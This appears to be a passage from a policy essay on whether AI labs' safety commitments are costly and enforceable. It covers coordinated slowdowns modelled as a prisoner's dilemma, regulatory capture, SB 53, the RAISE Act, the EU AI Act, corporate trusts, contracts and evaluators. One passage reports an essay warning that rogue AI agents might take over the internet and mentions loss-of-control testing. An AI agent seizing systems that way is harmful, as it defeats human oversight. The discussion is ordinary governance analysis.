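Amodei then listed nine decisions from the past year that he said had cost Anthropic a lot commercially and made AI safer. They included the Pentagon dispute, the Mythos delay, the biological filters, and Anthropic's support for SB 53 (California's AI safety law) and for controls on chip exports. The others were an essay on AI policy, a refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control, long public reports on its models, and a gift of 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund. He said these far outweighed Calvin's list.

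Some of these decisions may have cost less than Amodei implied. Export controls hold back Chinese competitors, and a law requiring safety reports is easier to comply with for a company that already writes them. The gift of stock is harder to explain as profitable, because it takes value directly from the owners. Apart from the Mythos delay, Amodei barely tried to quantify the sacrifices, so nobody can compare the totals of the two lists.

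Calvin's complaints and Amodei's examples are also compatible. Most of the complaints concern how fast Anthropic is developing AI and how freely it can change its rules, while the examples concern particular products, customers and laws. A company can turn down a contract on principle and still spend billions to develop AI faster. Amodei answers that both follow from the race to the top, which works best when the most careful lab is ahead. This defense is weakened by the fact that it lets almost any commercial success count as a contribution to safety. It would be more convincing if Anthropic said in advance how large a lead it needs and what it would give up once it had that lead.

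### Why four labs asked to slow down together

On September 12, 2026, the heads of four rival labs endorsed slower AI development within nine hours of each other. Amodei went first, publishing an essay that warned rogue agents might take over the internet, perhaps in as little as six months. Elon Musk, whose SpaceXAI had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, then wrote that "Dario is right". Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed later that day. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, suggested that endorsing a slowdown may have been the labs' only way to avoid a crackdown on terms they did not choose. Congress was under pressure to act before the midterm elections, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced AI.

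The labs had another reason to act jointly, which a simple example can show. Suppose four equal labs each consider delaying their next model. Delay postpones $1.5 billion of a lab's profit. If only one lab delays, it loses another $4 billion as customers move to its rivals. If only one carries on, it gains $4 billion from the other three. Suppose also that the leaders of each lab would pay $0.5 billion for the reduction in danger from any one delay, whether their own or a rival's. One lab's net result, in billions of dollars, is then:

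| | The other three delay | The other three carry on |
|---|---|---|
| This lab delays | +0.5 | −5.0 |
| This lab carries on | +5.5 | 0 |

A shared delay costs the lab $1.5 billion in profit, compared with $5.5 billion if it delays alone, and produces four times as much safety. All four labs prefer a shared delay to none, yet each would do $5 billion better by carrying on, whatever the others did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so an agreement needs some way to catch and punish a lab that cheats.

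In June, Anthropic urged labs to coordinate a pause but still argued against pausing alone, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Anthropic warned that labs could cheat secretly because "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" (quoted in Quartz, 2026).

Critics called this lip service. The post *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* on *LessWrong*, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, argued that rivals might join a lab that paused in earnest. Musk, for one, had often said that superintelligence was dangerous. In the example, a lab that pauses alone comes out ahead on average only if it is more than 91 percent sure that the other three will follow. If its leaders valued each delay at $1.5 billion instead of $0.5 billion, 47 percent would be enough. A lab that cares more about safety therefore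 needs less confidence that its rivals will follow. Musk's quick support in September slightly favors the critics, though agreeing with an essay requires much less sacrifice than stopping a training run.

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei proposed that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but Anthropic will try a wait of only 14 days without other labs.

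A shared slowdown has limits too. Amodei wrote in September that Chinese projects will pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China. Past that point, the four labs would lose ground to competitors, as a single lab would if it paused alone. They could also face the kind of competition-law accusations that helped break up the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. Anthropic seems aware of this, because it has asked for a mechanism that is "lawful" as well as verifiable.

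### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an investor and former Trump official, thought the September call might be an attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to benefit themselves. Strict rules might protect large labs from competition, because start-ups can't afford the lawyers and auditors that large labs can. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. "If you don't," he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". In August he had accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that license American drivers. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

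In July, Amodei had already answered a related accusation, that Anthropic wanted to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. He wrote that Anthropic had never asked for a ban and that mandatory safety tests should cover all capable systems, open or closed (Quartz, 2026). Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. In November, Amodei presented Anthropic's voluntary steps as evidence that it believed in the rules he was proposing. By then, the company had begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to that of employees.

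The November delay partly answers Sacks's challenge, since Anthropic slowed down before any law required it. OpenAI's pause from September 20 is weaker evidence, because an incident prompted it. Neither is conclusive, because a lab might gladly give up six weeks to obtain rules that hamper its smaller rivals for years. Its leaders could also sincerely fear AI and still prefer rules that favor them.

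The details of the rules would be better evidence about regulatory capture than the labs' motives are. Limits on the most powerful models mainly affect the labs that called for them. Expensive audits of every developer would most burden small companies and those that give their models away. If the labs support limits on themselves and oppose needless burdens on everyone else, the accusation of capture is much weaker.

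## Laws, contracts and company structures that make withdrawal costly

Anthropic can end its November delay at any time. Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter post *AI* that Amodei called the delay and his other voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments. A commitment that is no longer profitable is more secure if someone outside management, such as a regulator, shareholder or customer, can enforce it. The enforcer must be able to impose a loss large enough to change the company's decision, and the company must not be able to change the terms first.

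### The freedom to rewrite a policy

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue whose models take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. The law treats a single incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A developer that breaks its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect it.

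The company still decides most of what the framework contains. The law lists topics the framework must cover, including danger thresholds, safeguards and protection against theft, but sets no minimum standard for them. The company can rewrite the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A company that finds a safeguard too expensive can therefore change the framework and lawfully follow the new version. It could even release a model before publishing that version, although it must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day of release.

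Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. The pause commitment it removed from that policy in February 2026 was therefore probably never enforceable under the law. The law's ban on misleading statements applies more broadly, to anything a lab says about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the lab spoke reasonably and in good faith.

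Vague wording also helps a lab argue that it has kept its commitments. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models as good at hacking as this one. OpenAI said it had complied because the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods.

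SB 53 lets employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents sue if the company punishes them for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law. This could make a secret breach riskier, because these employees are the most likely to notice one.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law's purpose as producing evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the results, and the government checks their claims. On this view, the law deliberately leaves companies free to rewrite their frameworks because nobody yet knows which safeguards work best. The report still calls the law a first step. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

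New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and largely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed a narrower version in March 2026. The final law requires no third-party audits and has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. But labs must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can also write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). If the office sets minimum standards, labs in New York will have duties they can't rewrite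 themselves.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks to society at large. Most large developers follow a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in another way that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Under the safety chapter, a company must decide in advance how much risk it considers acceptable and must not go ahead with a model that exceeds that limit. This requirement comes closer to a pause commitment than anything in SB 53. But the company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and can revise them if it explains the change to the Commission's AI Office.

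| Law | Who enforces it | Largest fine | Who can change the duty | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's Attorney General | $1 million per violation | The company, by rewriting its framework; state lawmakers; Congress | Barely |
| RAISE Act | New York's Attorney General and a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The same, with rules from the new office | No, it starts in January 2027 |
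| EU AI Act and its code | European Commission | 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more | The company, by revising its criteria; EU lawmakers | Barely, since fines became possible in August 2026 |
| EU Digital Services Act | European Commission | 6% of worldwide revenue | EU lawmakers | Yes, against X |

The Commission's €120 million fine against X was its first under the Digital Services Act and equaled about 5 percent of X's 2024 revenue. The Act itself prohibits the conduct X was fined for, so X could not have avoided the fine by changing its own policies. The Commission did not fine X for dismissing its moderators, because the Act does not specify how many moderators a platform must employ.

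### A maximum fine compared with an earlier release

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter 2026 revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day. The largest fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which the company takes in about every eight minutes at that rate.

It is fairer to compare the penalty with profit than with revenue. If a new model raised Anthropic's revenue by 5 percent and the company kept 11 percent of the increase, which was its adjusted operating margin that quarter, each day of earlier release would bring in about $1 million of profit. If Anthropic broke its framework to release the model 30 days early, it would gain about $30 million and face a penalty of at most $1 million for a single violation. The Attorney General would have to prove about 30 violations to cancel the gain. SB 53 does not specify whether each day of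 noncompliance is a separate violation.

The fines in New York's original bill would have come closer to offsetting the 30-day gain. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that a first violation could originally have cost a lab up to $10 million and a later one up to $30 million, before the amendment lowered these limits to $1 million and $3 million. One repeat violation fined at the original maximum would have canceled the gain.

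The European limit on fines could change the decision. Anthropic would take in about $67 billion in a year at its third-quarter pace, and 3 percent of that is about $2 billion. With a maximum fine that large, the early release would be profitable only if the chance of paying the full amount were below 1.5 percent. The Act uses the previous year's revenue, so the limit rises as a company grows, but for a fast-growing company it is less than 3 percent of current revenue.

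A violation of SB 53 could still cost a lab more than the fine. The lawsuit might expose internal documents, frighten business customers and persuade lawmakers to pass stricter rules. Each of these would add to the exit cost, which is what a firm loses by withdrawing. But a lab that cares only about money could treat the fine as the price of an early release, as Meta reportedly did with scam advertisements.

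### Boards and trusts that can refuse a profit

Companies can also bind themselves without a new safety law, through their own structure or through agreements with outsiders.

| Device | Who can enforce it | Penalty | Who can change it | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders with a large enough stake | A court order or damages | A majority of shareholder votes | Hardly |
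| Anthropic's trust | Its trustees | Replacing directors | Probably the founders and employees together | Not in public |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its board and safety committee | Stopping a release or replacing directors | The Foundation, with state attorneys general watching | Not in public |
| Safety conditions in executive pay | The board | A smaller bonus | The board, usually every year | BP rewrote its conditions |
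| Contracts | The other party | Damages, higher interest or lost business | Both parties | Yes, outside AI |
| Insurance | The insurer | A higher premium or no cover | The insurer, at renewal | Little, for AI catastrophes |
| Suits over misleading statements | Shareholders and the US securities regulator | Damages and fines | Courts and lawmakers, though a company can word its claims more loosely | Yes, outside AI |
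| Embedded evaluators | Nobody, while access is voluntary | Bad publicity | The lab | Only just begun |

OpenAI's main business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside the owners' financial interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing for the share sale, states that the company's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Shareholders know about the purpose when they buy, which answers Friedman's objection that executives who sacrifice profit are spending other people's money.

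The legal form rarely compels a sacrifice, though. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, so people whom a dangerous model might harm cannot. In a listed company, the shareholders suing need 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Courts seldom overrule directors who made an informed decision and had no personal stake in it.

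Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was meant to add stronger protection. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who designed the trust, explains that it would gain the power over time to elect most of the board. Anthropic confirms in the filing that the trust can also remove those directors and that its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. Trustees without a financial interest lose no money when a safeguard is unprofitable, so they have less reason than an investor to abandon it.

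Before Anthropic sold shares to the public, the trust had less control than that in practice. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) counted seven board seats that October, four of which belonged to the trust. One of those four was vacant, so each side had three directors. The chief executive could break a tie, so the trust's directors could not outvote the others.

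The agreement that governs the trust is not public either. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could end it. Since the share sale, a special share held by the founders' company carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Outside investors would therefore struggle to force Anthropic to drop a safeguard, but the trust offers much less protection if the founders want to drop it.

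A nonprofit foundation appoints and can remove the directors of OpenAI's business, although it owned only about a quarter of the business after the October 2025 restructuring. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the restructuring after OpenAI accepted conditions on safety. The foundation's safety committee can stop a release, and the directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security questions.

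That is stronger on paper than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation, because directors must leave profit out of the decision instead of weighing it. But most of the foundation's directors also sat on the board of the business when the new structure began. A critic quoted by Fortune would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement should its structure get in the way of a share sale. The arrangement will be hardest to uphold when the safety committee wants to stop a product that investors are counting on.

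Boards can also tie part of an executive's pay to safety. In 2024, after Chinese hackers read US officials' email through its systems, Microsoft based a third of the individual performance part of senior executives' bonuses on cybersecurity. This gives executives a personal reason to care, but the money at stake is often small compared with the value of their shares. An executive with $100 million in stock loses $5 million if a delay lowers the share price by 5 percent, so a $500,000 safety bonus would not persuade them to accept the delay. The board can also drop the condition when it changes strategy, as BP's move to financial targets for pay shows.

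### Customers, lenders and insurers

A customer can write a safeguard into a contract and leave or claim damages if the lab removes it, but customers mostly ask for safeguards that protect themselves. Contracts that ruled out storing customers' data made it harder for Anthropic to keep a safeguard that protects the public. The Pentagon used its power as a customer to demand fewer limits on Claude.

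A contract can protect outsiders if their representatives can enforce it. In 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. More than 200 clothing brands then signed a binding agreement with trade unions to make their suppliers' factories safe. The unions took two brands to arbitration for moving too slowly, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million in a settlement. An AI lab could give a group that represents the public a similar right to take it to arbitration, but it would have to describe the safeguard precisely enough for an arbitrator to judge whether the lab had kept it in place.

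Lenders can impose a penalty without going to court. Enel, an Italian power company, sold bonds whose interest rate would rise by 0.25 percentage points if it missed a target for its carbon emissions. It missed the 2023 target after burning more coal during Europe's gas crisis, and the higher rate applied to roughly €10 billion of bonds, which costs Enel about €25 million a year. The penalty was not enough to make Enel meet the target, but Enel had agreed to it when it expected to succeed and could not cancel it alone after it failed.

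An insurer can likewise charge a careless lab more or refuse to cover it. This works best for common accidents, because the insurer has enough claims to estimate the risk. In late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude some AI liabilities from their policies, which suggests they found the risk hard to price. A lab that can't buy cover has to bear its own losses, but only until it goes bankrupt.

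### Suits over misleading statements

Investors can sue a listed company that misleads them about safety. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle US Securities and Exchange Commission charges that it had misled investors about the 737 MAX after two fatal crashes. Shareholders' claims can far exceed the fines in SB 53. If a false safety claim raised Anthropic's share price by $5 and investors bought 100 million shares at that price, they could seek $500 million.

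These suits punish deception, and a company that announces it is ending a safeguard isn't deceiving anyone. Anthropic has already told investors that it may rewrite its safety policy again, so a shareholder would struggle to claim they relied on it staying the same. The suits are most useful against decoupling, where a company leaves a policy on its website after it has stopped doing the work. They also give lawyers a reason to remove precise promises from public documents.

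### Evaluators inside the labs

Most of these measures depend on someone discovering that a lab has broken a commitment. Amodei has let embedded evaluators into Anthropic. They could notice that a team has lost its staff or that managers have overruled a test result, which published reports rarely mention.

Parekh notes that bank supervisors are the model, but their record shows that access is not enough without firm action. Before Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, supervisors had 31 open findings about its weaknesses, but they did not make the bank fix them in time. An evaluator invited by a lab has even less power, because the lab can withdraw the invitation.

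Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for a federal law addressed part of this problem. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would require labs to hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop labs from choosing the most lenient one. The proposal also included fines for false statements and a power to block risky models.

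### Laws also change, and promises can shrink

The strongest objection to relying on law is that businesses can lobby to change it. New York cut the largest fines in its AI safety law by 90 percent before the law took effect. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, by up to 16 months. A month later, EU negotiators agreed that a law on harm in supply chains would apply only to companies with more than 5,000 employees, instead of 1,000. They also dropped its requirement for a climate transition plan, so a company that had written one only because of the law could abandon it.

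Changing a law is still slower and more public than changing a company policy. BP withdrew its output target in a footnote, while the EU changes went through a public legislative process with votes in the European Parliament. A company also usually can't time a new law to suit a product launch.

Congress can also override state laws, and SB 53 itself gives way to federal law where the two conflict. A national law could be stronger than the state rules, but it could also replace them with very little. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticized OpenAI's policy proposal for explaining in far more detail how federal law would override the states than how anyone would measure the risks. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for any override to be "surgical", leaving states free to regulate matters such as child safety.

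Enforcement can also lead companies to promise less. Under SB 53, a lab can break a promise to keep a safeguard until an outside expert approves its removal, but it can almost never break a promise to "consider appropriate safeguards." If breaking either promise carries the same fine, a lab benefits from making the vaguer one. A company can also avoid failure by setting a threshold that its models already meet, as xAI did for honesty.

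A legal minimum would reduce this problem, because a lab could not avoid a duty by leaving it out of its framework. But lawmakers may pick the wrong minimum, and Anthropic found that a severe rule can discourage a company from admitting danger. Outside testing helps with both problems, because the lab no longer decides alone whether a rule applies to it.

### Proposals to bind every lab

In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argued that transparency laws such as SB 53 were no longer enough. He wanted AI regulated somewhat like aircraft, with mandatory outside testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. On November 30 he added limits on speed. His five principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

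- Labs would assess a model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
- The government or licensed testers would examine models and could block both training and release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the labs.
- A lab would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to improve the next one.
- A lab could not train or deploy models beyond certain levels of ability until its safety and security had caught up.

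These parts depend on one another. In the earlier example of four labs, each lab gained $5 billion by carrying on instead of delaying, whatever the others did. If a lab that cheats has an even chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $10 billion to deter it, which is 10,000 times the largest fine for one violation of SB 53. Blocking the model's release works better because it takes away the revenue the lab was trying to gain. But a government can block only what it knows about, so the plan needs evaluators inside the labs.

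The waiting period would slow work close to the center of Anthropic's business. Mowshowitz reads the company's filing for investors as a plan to use AI to build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. Its voluntary 14-day wait applies to research on making models more capable, while safety and security teams can use the new model at once. One company would struggle to maintain a wait several times as long on its own. If the law imposed it on all of them, they would lose time without falling behind one another. A law would also protect them from the kind of collusion accusation that helped break up the banks' climate alliance.

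Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a separate proposal the same day in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted "evolving limits" on how far AI may exceed human ability, and proof of sufficient safeguards before a lab passes each threshold. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers being better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

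A shared number would make it harder for a lab to redefine its own thresholds. But perplexity is an incomplete measure, because a lab can also train a model by rewarding it for finishing tasks, which may make it much more capable without improving its predictions of text. The word "evolving", like SB 53's frameworks, raises the question of who may change the limit. In a commentary on the proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That criticism has some merit if the labs set the thresholds and judge the safeguards themselves, but it is too harsh if an independent body does so.

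Neither proposal is law. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's ideas were received coldly outside Anthropic. Stanton (2026) thought in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that their chances might improve when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, though the White House could still resist.

A government that can block a model could also use that power against a company it dislikes. Amodei's June proposal would limit the power to the four named dangers and add protections against political favoritism. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gives it a particular reason to want those protections.
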